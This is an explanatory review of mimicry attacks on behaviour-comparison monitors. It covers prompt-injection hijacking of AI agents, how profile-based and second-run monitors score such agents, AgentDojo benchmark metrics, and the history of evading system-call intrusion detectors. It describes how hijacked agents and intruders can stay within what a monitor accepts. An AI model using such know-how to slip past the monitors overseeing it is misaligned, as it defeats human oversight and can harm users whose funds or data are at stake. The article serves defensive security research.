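# Mimicry attacks against behaviour-comparison monitors for AI agents

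## Hijacked agents and monitors that compare behaviour

A behaviour-comparison monitor is a security program that compares an AI agent's actions with a reference and raises an alarm when the result suggests that an outsider has taken control of the agent. A mimicry attack keeps the behaviour the monitor observes within what it accepts as normal. The term predates AI agents. From 1996, computer scientists built detectors that learned how ordinary programs behave from their system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. In 2002, researchers showed that an intruder could do harm while staying within the learned pattern. Monitors for AI agents now rely on similar comparisons.

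### Agents and planted instructions

In this field, an agent is a language model run in a loop with access to tools such as email, banking or web search. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into steps. The model receives standing instructions from the developer and a request from the user. It may fetch reference material, and may reason in writing about what to do next. It then produces a tool call, which names a tool and fills in its arguments. Software outside the model executes the call, the result goes back into the model's working text, and the loop starts again.

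*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer money to Alice but does not include her account number. The agent looks up the number with a banking tool and passes it to the transfer tool. The user chose the recipient but left the account number for a tool to supply. An instruction that lets outside content supply a value or decide an action is a delegation, and much useful agent work depends on delegation.

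The full record of a run is its trajectory. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, write it as

T = (u, W, (r₁, a₁, x₁, o₁), …, (rₙ, aₙ, xₙ, oₙ))

where u is the user's instruction and W holds background facts such as the user's identity and contacts. Each inner bracket is one step: the model's reasoning r, the tool a, the arguments x and the observation o that came back. In the transfer to Alice, her account number first appears in o₁ and then again in x₂. Each observation shapes the next action, and neither the user nor the agent wrote it.

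Indirect prompt injection exploits that gap. An attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model acts on them as if they were part of its job. Wang and colleagues trace the weakness to the model reading trusted requests and untrusted tool results in a single text. Markers can label the parts, but the model can ignore the labels. The US AI Safety Institute calls such attacks "agent hijacking" in *AgentDojo-Inspect*, its software kit for testing agents. The attacker is usually assumed to control only some of what the tools return, and not the user's request, the model or the tools' own code.

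In the hijacked version of the example, content from a tool leads the agent to pay someone called Mallory. In both the honest and hijacked runs, the agent looks something up and makes a transfer based on information from a tool.

Hijacked runs also vary in how much the attacker takes over. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built a corpus of 12,536 synthetic trajectories in which an attacked run starts harmlessly, meets a poisoned observation and then takes at least one step for the attacker. In a full hijack, every later step serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, only one or two do before the agent returns to the user's task. In delayed execution, the agent continues harmless work for a while before the hijacked step. The corpus has a separate class for runs in which the agent read the planted instruction but refused it, since those agents were not compromised.

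### Reading text and comparing behaviour

Many detectors look for the planted instruction itself. They scan a web page or email before the agent acts on it, often by asking a second language model whether the text contains an injected command. According to *AgentWatcher* (2026), existing detectors' accuracy drops sharply as the text gets longer, and their verdicts are hard to interpret because they have no explicit rule for what counts as an injection. *APEX* (2026) makes the more basic objection that such methods assume hostile text can be separated from harmless text, an assumption that fails when an injected instruction is phrased as ordinary, task-relevant content.

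Other monitors judge what the agent does. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations and measured each by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On prompt injections, monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99, while monitors that judged the content of the conversation got 0.52, close to chance. The design of the test probably explains much of the gap, because the harmless runs contained the same planted instructions as the harmful ones and differed in whether the agent obeyed. A content monitor that correctly spotted every injection would still fail to separate the two groups. The test is therefore fair to monitors meant to catch compromised agents but harsh on those meant to catch hostile web pages.

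The action-judging monitors in that experiment relied on the judgement of language models. A behaviour-comparison monitor needs a reference to compare behaviour with, and designers have mostly taken it from one of two sources.

Some monitors compare an agent's behaviour with a learned profile, a model of normal behaviour built from earlier, legitimate runs. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) credit this idea to software security. Their system learns the usual order of tool calls and the conditions that normally hold between them. In a clinic's triage agent, for instance, the tools that analyse symptoms normally run before those that recommend a department, so a run that recommends a department first is abnormal. So is a run that sends a patient with foot pain to ear, nose and throat, because the department doesn't match the symptom even though the tools ran in the usual order.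 On test sets from healthcare and corporate procurement, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours, the system scored 0.93 and 0.96 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies caught.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) also records where each argument came from. An account number from the user's own contact list would look different in its profile from one in a stranger's email, even if the tool calls were otherwise identical. The system blocked 94.3% of successful injections and let through about 95% of harmless runs. The agent itself reports where its arguments came from, and an attacker may have hijacked it, so the system does not rely on these reports alone. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network on 5,752 good trajectories to compress and rebuild sequences of steps.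 It treats runs as anomalies if the network rebuilds them badly or if they fit poorly with the stated task.

The other source of a reference is a second run of the same agent under changed conditions, which requires no history. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the user's request with a neutral one, runs the agent again on the same tool results, and treats a tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of hijacking. This tests for user dependence, the degree to which an action would change if the user's request were different or absent. If the user asked for a payment to Alice, that payment should be missing from the second run, because a plain account lookup gives the agent no other reason to make it. A payment to Mallory that results from a planted instruction should still appear, since the instruction remains in the tool results.

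At each step in *ActGuard* (2026), the model names its chosen action and a set of plausible next tools. The monitor uses that short forecast as its reference, instead of a stored profile or a full second run.

### Why mimicry matters here

Disguising an agent's actions from a monitor that compares behaviour is harder than disguising words from a monitor that reads text, because the harmful action still has to happen. However, a profile monitor accepts any behaviour that matches its learned profile, and a monitor that uses a second run accepts any behaviour that appears to depend on the user's request. The security of either design therefore depends on how much harm an attacker can do within the behaviour it accepts.

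An attacker can do a lot while still matching a crude profile. A profile that held only tool names and their order would record "look up, then transfer" as normal, so a payment to Mallory would match it. *ActGuard* therefore checks the arguments when the choice of tool looks ordinary, since an attacker may keep a reasonable tool and change only an address or a link.

Some evidence suggests that hijacked runs are harder to detect when they resemble normal ones, even if nobody designed the resemblance. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained a simple classifier on surface features of their trajectories. It caught 88.0% of full hijacks but only 8.2% of partial ones, where most of the run still served the user. The runs were synthetic and the classifier was a deliberately weak baseline, so the figures show which cases are hard but are little guide to how better monitors would perform.

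A monitor can also make the opposite error and stop honest delegations, which it will tend to do if it flags every action that outside content influences. The transfer to Alice, for example, is legitimate, yet one of its arguments comes entirely from outside content. Wang and colleagues found that many defences look effective on existing benchmarks because they suppress outside content, but do poorly on tasks where the agent has to rely on it.

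### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on agent monitors comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four workplaces with working tools and dummy data: an office suite with email, calendar and file storage; a Slack workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each workplace has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which specify what an attacker wants, such as getting hold of a security code. Each pairing of a user task with an injection task from the same workplace is one attack case. Code then checks the state of the simulated workplace to decide whether each task succeeded. The designers avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

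| Workplace | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attack cases, 2024 | Cases used by Pramod and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 142 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 947 |

The number of attack cases differs between papers. Zhu and colleagues use 629, while Ahad and colleagues use 949 in one analysis and 629 as a check. The 320 extra cases almost certainly come from new injection tasks that the US AI Safety Institute wrote for Workspace, since eight new tasks across 40 user tasks would add that many. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page, the institute extended the benchmark for a joint exercise with its British counterpart. Pramod and colleagues kept the 947 pairs for which they had usable run logs.

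The same monitor on the same agent could get different overall scores on the two sets just because the mix of workplaces differs. Workspace supplies 38% of the cases in the smaller set and 59% in the larger one, and some workplaces are easier to attack than others. Against GPT-4o, Debenedetti and colleagues' attack succeeded in 92% of Slack cases, far above its average.

AgentDojo also provides a rough estimate of how often a hijacked run needs only the tools an honest one does. In 17% of the original cases, the tools required for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attacker's task. A monitor that looked only at which tools the agent used would have no evidence of the attack in those cases.

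### How researchers score a monitor

Debenedetti and colleagues defined the three measures that most later work uses. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent completes every step, so a half-completed attack counts as a failure.

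A low score for utility under attack may result from what happens after an alarm rather than from poor detection. Zhu and colleagues point out that a perfect text detector that halts the agent at every injection would score 0%, because it would also halt the runs in which the agent was about to ignore the injection and finish its work. A monitor that waits for a hijacked action can let those runs continue.

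The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that a monitor flags. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o as the agent, a small trained text classifier flagged 61.86% of harmless runs, which would make it unusable. Because real attacks are rare, even a modest rate means that most alarms are false. If one run in a thousand is hijacked, a monitor that catches every attack and flags 5% of harmless runs will raise about fifty false alarms for each true one. Pramod and colleagues therefore compare monitors by how many attacks they catch while the false positive rate stays under a fixed limit of 10%.

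These measures are reliable only if the code that computes them is correct. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) scored the same 258 recorded attack runs twice. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's target tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when the scoring also checked the arguments. In the banking example, the tool-only rule would record a legitimate payment to Alice as a theft. Shaw also found a test program that counted ordinary task failures as false rejections by the defence, so an agent with no defence appeared to reject harmless work.

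The last distinction is between static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks written without the defence in mind, and adaptive tests, in which the attacker may adjust to the defence and try repeatedly. Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that it is very easy to build a weak defence that still stops any particular attack, and they intended AgentDojo as a framework to which others would add new attacks. Picking the most effective of four stock phrasings for each case raised attack success by about ten percentage points, even with no knowledge of any defence.

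Static tests have also become less informative as models improve. In Shaw's trial of a recent frontier model, gpt-5.6-terra, one attack in 43 succeeded with no defence in place, so a monitor would have had almost nothing to prevent. Static tests are limited more directly in assessing mimicry, because an attack designed without considering the monitor can resemble normal behaviour only by accident.

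## System-call profiles and the first mimicry result, 1996 to 2002

The learned profiles in today's agent monitors follow a design introduced by researchers at the University of New Mexico. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) modelled their design on the immune system because it reacts to whatever is foreign to the body without a prior description of each germ. They wanted a definition of a computer's normal behaviour that was small enough to check continuously and specific enough that an intrusion would violate it.

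Most earlier detectors of this kind had profiled users, whose habits vary and change over time. Forrest and colleagues instead profiled programs, and only those that run with administrator rights, such as mail servers. These programs do a narrow job in much the same way every day, and they can do the most damage if an intruder subverts them. A program needs system calls to do almost any damage to the rest of the machine, so the group monitored those calls.

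### The detector

During training, the detector records a program's trace, the ordered list of its system calls, while the program does ordinary work. It slides a fixed-length window along the trace, one call at a time, and stores each distinct run of calls. During monitoring, it slides the same window along new traces and counts each run missing from the store as a mismatch. The detector ignores timing and arguments, so a call that opens a file looks the same whichever file it opens. The group knew that some intrusions might show up only in the information they had left out, but chose to see how well the simple version would work.

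For each system call, the 1996 detector stored which calls had followed it at each distance from one up to k. This is slightly looser than storing every run of six consecutive calls, which is how later accounts usually describe the detector. A trace of L calls contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs of calls within that distance, and the anomaly score was the share of them missing from the store. In the group's example, changing one call in a trace of eight, with k = 3, left 4 of the 18 pairs unmatched, a score of 22%. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, switched to whole runs. They used a length of ten as a safety margin, although their tests suggested that about six would be enough.

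The main finding in 1996 was that normal behaviour needed little storage. The group sent 112 test messages through sendmail, a large and complicated mail server, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, about 1,500 pairs described the whole recording. The group estimated that these pairs covered one in two million of the patterns that Unix's system calls could form. Other programs were easy to distinguish from sendmail, with roughly 5% to 32% of their pairs missing from its profile. Successful attacks on sendmail and on a printing program were harder to distinguish, with between 0.3% and 4.2% of pairs missing, because most of an attacked program's trace is still ordinary work.

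Those scores looked good partly because the group added any mismatch from a harmless message to the store, which guaranteed that the test messages scored zero. The experiment gave no estimate of false alarms. To estimate the false-alarm rate, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded 2,766 real print jobs on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) over two weeks. They trained on 700 jobs and set the threshold just low enough to catch the one printing attack they had. About one in a hundred of the remaining jobs raised a false alarm, or two a day. Some of these alarms pointed to real faults, such as a print job so large that the program ran out of disk space.

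Hofmeyr and colleagues also distinguished normal behaviour from legal behaviour. A program's code allows many paths that the program rarely or never takes, and they wanted the detector to flag a path that was legal but unusual. They preferred missed attacks to false alarms because further layers of defence could make up for misses. If each of n independent layers misses an attack with probability p, the attack gets past all of them with probability pⁿ, whereas false alarms add up from layer to layer. This argument assumes that the layers miss attacks independently, which is reasonable for attackers who don't know the layers are there. If an attacker studies the layers and finds one attack that passes all of them, the extra layers give no protection against it.

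### Accepting what training never contained

A store of short runs accepts more than the traces it came from. Suppose a program makes seven kinds of system call, a to g, and training produces two traces:

a b c d e

f c d b g

The trace f c d e never occurred in training, but a detector with windows of three calls accepts it because f c d occurs in the second training trace and c d e in the first. Both traces contain c d, and the detector ignores any calls before the current window. In general, with windows of length k, an accepted trace can switch from one training trace to another wherever the two share k − 1 consecutive calls.

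Suppose that f gives the program administrator's rights, that e writes to a file, and that harm requires calling e at some point after f. Neither training trace contains both calls. The table shows which traces detectors with different windows would accept, excluding those too short to fill a window.

| Window length | Stored runs | Accepted traces in which e follows f |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ab, bc, cd, de, fc, db, bg | Infinitely many, including f c d e and f c d b c d e |
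| 3 | abc, bcd, cde, fcd, cdb, dbg | Only f c d e |
| 4 | abcd, bcde, fcdb, cdbg | None |

Longer windows close the gap in this example, but they cause more false alarms, because harmless new behaviour also tends to be a recombination of old behaviour. Inoue and Somayaji (2007), in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*, measured this increase on traces from named, a program that looks up internet addresses, using 21 days of training data and 12 days of test data. Storing whole runs produced about 9 false alarms a day with windows of six and 34 with windows of ten.

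Inoue and Somayaji also compared whole runs with the looser pair method of 1996, which checks each position in the window separately and so accepts combinations of calls that never appeared together in a single run. With windows of six and the same training, the whole-run method accepted 958 different runs, while the pair method accepted 9.42 million. The pair method raised only about one false alarm every four days, roughly a thirty-fifth as many as the whole-run method. Inoue and Somayaji concluded that the pair method deserved more use, but conceded that its breadth leaves more room for mimicry. Accepting nearly ten thousand times as many runs cut false alarms by a factor of only 35, so most of the extra runs were apparently ones that harmless use of the program never produced.

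### pH, a detector that slows programs down

Wagner and Soto would later test a descendant called pH, short for "process homeostasis". Somayaji and Forrest built it into the Linux kernel, where it monitored every running program and responded without waiting for an administrator (*Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, 2000). It used the pair method with windows of six system calls.

pH treats a call as anomalous if any pair in its window is missing from the profile, and counts the anomalous calls, m, among the program's last 128. While m is above zero, each further call has to wait for 2ᵐ time units, multiplied by a factor that the administrator sets. The attacks the group had studied produced mismatches in bursts, so an exponential delay would hit them hard while leaving a program with one stray mismatch almost unaffected. With the factor at 4 and a time unit of a hundredth of a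 second, four recent anomalies delay each call by 0.64 seconds. Ten delay it by 41 seconds, and eighteen by nearly three hours.

Somayaji and Forrest ran what would now be called a static test of pH, using three attacks that were not adapted to evade it. Two were on a remote-login program, one through a hidden password and one through a memory error, and they caused only a handful of anomalies. The delays slowed the intruder's session but did not keep the intruder out. Both attacks failed once pH was also set to stop suspicious programs from launching other programs. The third attack, which used sendmail to exploit a flaw in Linux, caused 47 anomalies in a single process and ran into delays of at least two hours.

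Monitoring added little overhead, and a long compilation took only about 4% longer. False alarms were more of a nuisance, because delaying the program that controls the screen could freeze a user's whole session.

Somayaji and Forrest themselves pointed out two weaknesses an attacker could exploit. pH kept learning after its initial training, so it might come to accept an intrusion as normal. Any user of the machine could also read the stored profiles, which an attacker could use to design an attack that was harder to detect. The graded response offers no protection against an attack that produces no mismatches, because m stays at zero and the program runs at full speed.

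### A model taken from the program's code

Training never covers everything a program might legitimately do. In *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis* (2001), David Wagner and Drew Dean avoided training. Their system analysed the program's code in advance to work out which sequences of system calls it could produce, then raised an alarm at any other sequence. Because a harmless run always follows the code, the system raised almost no false alarms.

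The analysis still has to simplify, which introduces "impossible paths" that the model allows but the program could never take. For example, if a program calls the same function from two places, a model that doesn't track where the call came from will allow a trace that enters the function from one place and returns to the other. This is the same splice as in the toy example, with a shared function in place of a shared stretch of calls.

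Wagner and Dean saw that an attacker might use such paths, but mentioned this only in passing in a paper mostly about false alarms. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, credit them with first suggesting mimicry attacks against detectors that monitor programs, and quote their conclusion that "the primary defense against mimicry attacks lies in high-precision models".

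Matching a model more closely to the code helps only up to a point, however. Inoue and Somayaji argue that if a code-based model and a learned profile observe the same features, the code-based model accepts at least as many attacks. With windows of six system calls, for example, the code-based model has to include every six-call sequence the code could produce, while the learned profile includes only those seen in training. When Somayaji and Forrest trained pH, the remote-login program already contained the code for the hidden password, but nobody used the password during training, so pH flagged its later use. A model built from the same code would have treated it as legitimate.

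### When mimicry is possible

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, turned the side remark into a question with a computable answer. Let Σ be the set of system calls and Σ* the set of all finite sequences of them. They define two subsets of Σ*:

- A is the set of traces that the detector accepts without an alarm.
- M is the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal, consisting of a given harmful sequence and variants with the same effect.

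A trace in both A and M does the harm without raising an alarm, so mimicry is possible exactly when A ∩ M ≠ ∅. In the toy example, where M is the set of traces in which e follows f, the intersection is {f c d e} for windows of three and empty for windows of four.

Stated this way, the condition is nearly a tautology, but it is useful because a computer can check it whenever A and M are both regular languages. A regular language is a set of sequences that a finite-state machine can recognise. Such a machine reads one symbol at a time and has no memory beyond which of a fixed number of states it is in. Forrest's detector is easy to write as a finite-state machine. With windows of six, whether it accepts the next call depends only on that call and the previous five, so each state is a list of five calls. Each stored run permits one move from one state to another, and any other call leads to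 an alarm state that the machine never leaves. The machine starts from the five calls the program had made when the attacker took over.

M needs its own machine, for which three states are enough in the toy example: f has not occurred, f has occurred, and e has occurred after f. To test the intersection, the algorithm runs both machines on the same calls and tracks their states as a pair. If the machines have p and q states, there are at most pq pairs. The algorithm searches from the starting pair for one in which the detector has raised no alarm and M's machine has reached its goal state. It expands each pair at most once, trying each system call once, so the work grows in proportion to pq times the number of system calls, which is polynomial.

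With windows of three, the detector allows either b or e after f c d, and choosing e completes the harm. With windows of four, f c d can continue only with b and then g, where the path ends. The other possible start, a, never leads to f. This exhausts the search and proves that no accepted trace does the harm. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the detector's machine had a few thousand states, M's had about half a dozen, and the search took under a second.

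The method also works for detectors that tolerate occasional mismatches, because the machine can count them. A detector that raises an alarm at the seventh mismatch needs seven times as many states. One that raises an alarm when mismatches become too frequent among the last 20 windows needs about 60,000 times as many, which is finite but not trivial. The test still runs in polynomial time if either A or M, but not both, is context-free. Context-free languages are a broader class than regular languages and can describe properly nested function calls. If both A and M are context-free, no general algorithm can decide whether they overlap.

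An empty intersection proves that the monitor accepts no trace in M, but it proves nothing about other ways of doing the same damage that M leaves out. An attacker needs only one trace in the intersection, while a general guarantee for the defender requires an M that contains every harmful trace. Such an M would be a complete specification of harm, which nobody had for a Unix server. Even a complete M would cover only harm that involves system calls, although Wagner and Soto expected the damage an intruder could do without them to be limited.

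The same imbalance applies to A. An attacker can work from an incomplete copy of the detector's store, because the full store accepts every trace that the partial one accepts. But a defender has to model everything the detector accepts, including the mismatches it tolerates.

### The FTP server experiment

Wagner and Soto tested the framework on pH, the only system of its kind whose source code they could obtain. They trained it for two days on hundreds of large downloads from a file-transfer (FTP) server. They then chose a publicly available attack on that server more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it.

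Next they built A from the learned profile, counting a trace as accepted only if it caused no mismatches. They built M from the original attack and variants of it with the same effect. The intersection of A and M was empty. Three of the system calls in the original attack were not on any accepted path, so the profile had ruled out the attack in that form.

They then defined a new M for a modified attack that would do similar harm by giving the intruder administrator access. This time the intersection was not empty, and the search produced a trace with zero mismatches, so pH would not have slowed the attack at any setting. Once the search software existed, the work took a few hours.

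These results show that an empty intersection rules out only the modelled attack. A defender who had run only the first search would have correctly proved that no accepted trace matched that attack, but the detector would still have been open to another that was about as damaging.

Wagner and Soto also checked the trace with stide, a separate program that uses the whole-run method, against the profile from the same training. It too found zero mismatches. Stide is slightly stricter than pH, because the pair method accepts everything the whole-run method does. Wagner and Soto showed that the accepted traces included a harmful one, but they never turned it into a working exploit or ran it against a machine protected by pH. This left open whether an intruder could carry it out in practice.

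Kymie Tan, Kevin Killourhy and Roy Maxion had already partly closed that gap with their own attack on stide, published in October 2002, about a month before Wagner and Soto's paper. According to Inoue and Somayaji's 2007 comparison, Tan's team produced a full implementation. The two teams worked independently and used different methods, yet their results agreed, so the FTP result is unlikely to have been a quirk of one server or one search program.

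### What the result assumes

The analysis assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works and can predict most of its stored profile. Wagner and Soto argued that the code of any popular detector would leak, and that machines with the same software and configuration would learn similar profiles. Earlier evidence on the second point is less clear-cut. Hofmeyr and colleagues had profiled the same printing program on the same operating system at MIT and at their own university, and the two profiles shared only 141 runs of system calls, which was 29% of the MIT profile and 40% of the other.

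Differences that large would make a particular machine's full profile hard to guess. Wagner and Soto argue that an attacker needs only the part that similar machines share. Neither study tested whether an attacker could build a harmful trace from that shared part, and Wagner and Soto said they had not measured how much the diversity of profiles would hinder an attacker.

They also assumed that the takeover leaves no trace in the system calls. Many attacks of the period exploited a memory error to make a program run the intruder's instructions. Exploiting the error changes what the program does next without making a system call, so a system-call detector has nothing to observe until the intruder starts to act, and from then on the intruder chooses the calls.

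A mimicry attack requires the attacker to choose the program's system calls, and not every attack allows this. Inoue and Somayaji reviewed the attacks in the 1996 experiments and found only one that could reasonably have been adapted into a mimicry attack, which exploited a memory error in sendmail's logging. In most of the others, the attacker supplied an input that made the program's own code do damage, for example by getting sendmail to write a message over a file of the attacker's choosing, but the program determined the sequence of calls. Somayaji had helped build the original detector and had some stake in the argument, but the descriptions of the attacks support it.

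The FTP experiment probably made the attacker's task harder than it would be on a working server, because Wagner and Soto trained the monitor on a server that only sent large files. More varied use would add runs to the store but not remove any, so A could only grow. However, they tested only one attack on one server, with one operating system in its default configuration. They judged this "enough to establish the presence of a risk" but not enough to measure it. A newer version of pH had already lengthened its window to nine calls, but they did not test whether that helped.

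Inoue and Somayaji accept that mimicry works but dispute how much it should matter. By 2006, anomaly detectors were used far less than virus scanners and firewalls, which determined attackers also get around. Inoue and Somayaji attribute this to the need for training and the expectation of false alarms. They argue that designers who concentrated on resisting mimicry made both problems worse, or moved to code-based models that miss whole classes of attack. This is a fair account of why administrators did not adopt the detectors, but a weaker prediction of what would have happened if they had, since attackers had little reason to adapt to a defence that hardly anyone used.

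Wagner and Soto urged researchers to publish an analysis of evasion with every new detector and to release the code so that others could test it. They also wanted stored profiles to be as small and precise as possible, and detectors to check which calls failed and what arguments each call carried. From 2003, other researchers built detectors that read arguments, and later built others that compared replicas of a program.

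## Richer models and replicas in intrusion detection, 2003 to 2023

After 2002, designers tried to remove harmful traces from A, the set of traces a detector accepts, mostly by recording more about each system call. In the toy example, the splice f c d e passed because both occurrences of c d looked the same in the record. A richer record can distinguish them by what the calls contained, where in the program they came from, or what a second program was doing at the same moment.

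### Reading the arguments

Mutz, Valeur and colleagues (2006), in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, profiled the system-call arguments that sequence detectors ignore. They extended a system that they had first published with Christopher Kruegel in 2003. For each program and each kind of call, the system learns the usual length of a text argument, how evenly its characters are distributed, its structure (such as the pattern of slashes and words in a file path), and whether its values come from a small fixed set.

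The length model needs only the mean length μ and the variance σ² from training. For an argument of length l greater than μ, it uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, to bound the probability of so large a deviation:

p(l) = σ² / (l − μ)²

If file names average 20 characters with a variance of 25, a name of 30 characters scores 0.25 and one of 120 characters scores 0.0025. A Bayesian network, which is a chart of how probabilities depend on one another, combines the scores of the models. The network gives less weight to a model whose training values varied widely. Adding the scores instead produced about twice as many false alarms at settings where both methods caught every attack.

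The system ignores the order of calls, so it removes a different part of A than a sequence detector does. An attacker who faces both needs a trace whose call order and arguments are both normal.

On a public test set from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, argument models caught all 25 attacks and raised 39 false alarms. Forrest's sliding window missed three and raised 208 false alarms. The test was static, and all 25 attacks exploited memory errors. On the group's own mail server, the argument models raised 15 false alarms in five days. Monitoring caused no noticeable delay on a file server busy enough to fill its network connection.

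Mutz and colleagues came closer to testing mimicry when they ran their system against the FTP attack that Wagner and Soto had started from. The system flagged 86 calls, 84 of them because an argument contained binary data unlike anything in training. Most of the 84 were repeated attempts to find settings that worked, but the attack needed at least one such call to succeed. Wagner and Soto had assumed that a takeover leaves no trace in the system calls, but this one apparently left a trace in the arguments. Mutz and colleagues argued that disguising the order of the calls would not remove it, though they did not run a disguised version.

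They also conceded that an attack whose arguments were indistinguishable from normal ones would pass. This limit matters for agents because the account number in a payment to Mallory has the same length and format as the one in a payment to Alice, so a model of the argument's form would accept it. A model that accepted only values seen in training would flag the payment to Mallory, but also every honest payment to a new recipient.

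### Checking where a call came from

When one function in a program calls another, the program stores a return address, which marks where to resume afterwards. The list of return addresses at a system call therefore shows which chain of functions led to it. *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection* (Gao, Reiter and Song, 2004) compared detectors that read this list from the program's memory at each system call. The paper called this approach "gray-box" because the detector looks inside the running program but does not analyse its code.

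Suppose that in the toy example both traces make the calls c d through the same function, which the program calls from two different places. The return addresses then differ, so a detector that records them treats the two occurrences of c d as different events, and the splice f c d e is no longer in A. Gao and colleagues state that, in general, recording more about each call or remembering more previous calls can only shrink the accepted set if the rest of the design stays the same.

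To measure the effect, they trained detectors on between four and nine million system calls from each of four web and file servers. They then searched exhaustively for traces that the detectors would accept and that would add an administrator account to the machine. For one version of the Apache web server, the shortest such trace had 28 calls when the detector recorded return addresses and stored one previous call. No such trace existed when it stored two or more. Reading the addresses made a long compilation about 6% slower.

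Gao and colleagues did not measure false alarms. They assumed that training had covered all of a program's normal behaviour, though earlier researchers had found such coverage hard to achieve.

The return addresses also sit in the program's own memory, where an attacker who has taken over the program can change them. Earlier designers had largely dismissed this possibility, but Gao and colleagues showed that forging the addresses worked on a small test program, including against a detector implemented by the researchers who had proposed checking the full list.

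Forgery adds no traces to A. The search that found the 28-call trace already assumed an attacker who could forge addresses, so its results still stand. The forgery experiment showed that foreign code can produce a matching record. Forging required up to a few kilobytes of extra data for one of the file servers, and some vulnerabilities leave an attacker less room than that.

Gao and colleagues suggested moving parts of the program to random places in memory so that an attacker would not know which addresses to forge, but they admitted that code already running inside the program could search for those addresses. Another group had the operating system keep its own copy of the list, out of the program's reach. According to Inoue and Somayaji, this stopped attackers from falsifying the record but interrupted the program much more often, and an attacker could still imitate whatever was normal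 at the current point in the program.

Agent monitors that track where an argument came from, such as Agent-Sentry, have to guard against the same kind of forgery.

### Padding the record with secret calls

Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi (2007), in *An Efficient Technique for Preventing Mimicry and Impossible Paths Execution Attacks*, kept Forrest's simple detector but changed the traces it received. They added an operating system module that learns where a program's calls come from and pads each protected call with its own extra calls, which appear in the detector's record but have no effect. The detector then trains on the padded traces.

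In the toy example, the module might add a dummy g after c in the first trace and a dummy a after c in the second. The recorded traces become a b c g d e and f c a d b g. They no longer share any two consecutive calls, so a detector with windows of three rejects any sequence that switches from one to the other, and f c d e raises an alarm at its first window. The module also pads only calls that come from known places in the program, so calls from foreign code are recorded without padding and fail to match.

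Bruschi and colleagues reported a slowdown of 5.9% on a web server. The figure covers only time spent in system calls, where the module added 15.13 milliseconds to 252.28 while someone browsed a 500-kilobyte test site. To limit the slowdown, they padded only the calls on a list of 22 dangerous system calls and the calls close to them.

Bruschi and colleagues supported the security of the design with worked examples and reported no tests against attacks. The module chooses the padding once, during training, so the protection lasts only as long as attackers can't learn or predict the padding. Bruschi and colleagues conceded this and said that some other attacks would still work, including a 2005 technique by Kruegel's group that had already defeated detectors that check return addresses.

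### The price of a more detailed profile

Inoue and Somayaji compared several of these designs by counting how many observations each can distinguish. With c kinds of system call and a window of w calls, Forrest's pair method distinguishes about wc². A detector that records the chain of functions behind each call distinguishes about c·nʰ, where n is the number of places in the code that can lead to a system call and h is the maximum depth of the chain. If c = 100, w = 6, n = 100 and h = 5, the pair method distinguishes about 60,000 observations and the function-chain detector about a trillion.

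A larger space leaves less room for mimicry, but a learned profile needs more training to cover its normal part, and any gap produces false alarms. Inoue and Somayaji found that published false alarm rates roughly followed the size of the space, though they said the data made comparison difficult.

The argument models are a partial exception. They observe far more than Forrest's detector does, yet raised fewer than a fifth as many false alarms on the same data, because they generalise. A length model, for example, accepts a range of lengths rather than only those in its training data. How a profile generalises therefore matters as well as how much it observes, but generalising also gives attackers room to imitate normal behaviour.

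Inoue and Somayaji recommended that a detector combine the results of several simple profiles, each covering a different kind of behaviour and tuned to raise few false alarms. This would cover more attacks, but they accepted that each profile might then miss more mimicry.

### Two servers and one request

A second running program can replace much of a detailed profile because it provides a fresh reference for every request. Gao, Reiter and Song built a detector on this idea in *Behavioral Distance for Intrusion Detection* (2005). Their detector is the closest precursor to the agent monitors that compare two runs.

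Some systems already used output voting, which sends each request to several servers and compares their answers. This catches a server that gives a wrong answer but misses one that answers correctly while attacking other machines. Gao and colleagues therefore compared the servers' behaviour as well as their answers. The servers had to be different, because an attack on a flaw shared by two identical programs could change both in the same way. One server ran on Linux and the other on Windows, and in some tests the server programs differed too. A third machine passed each request to both servers and collected their system calls.

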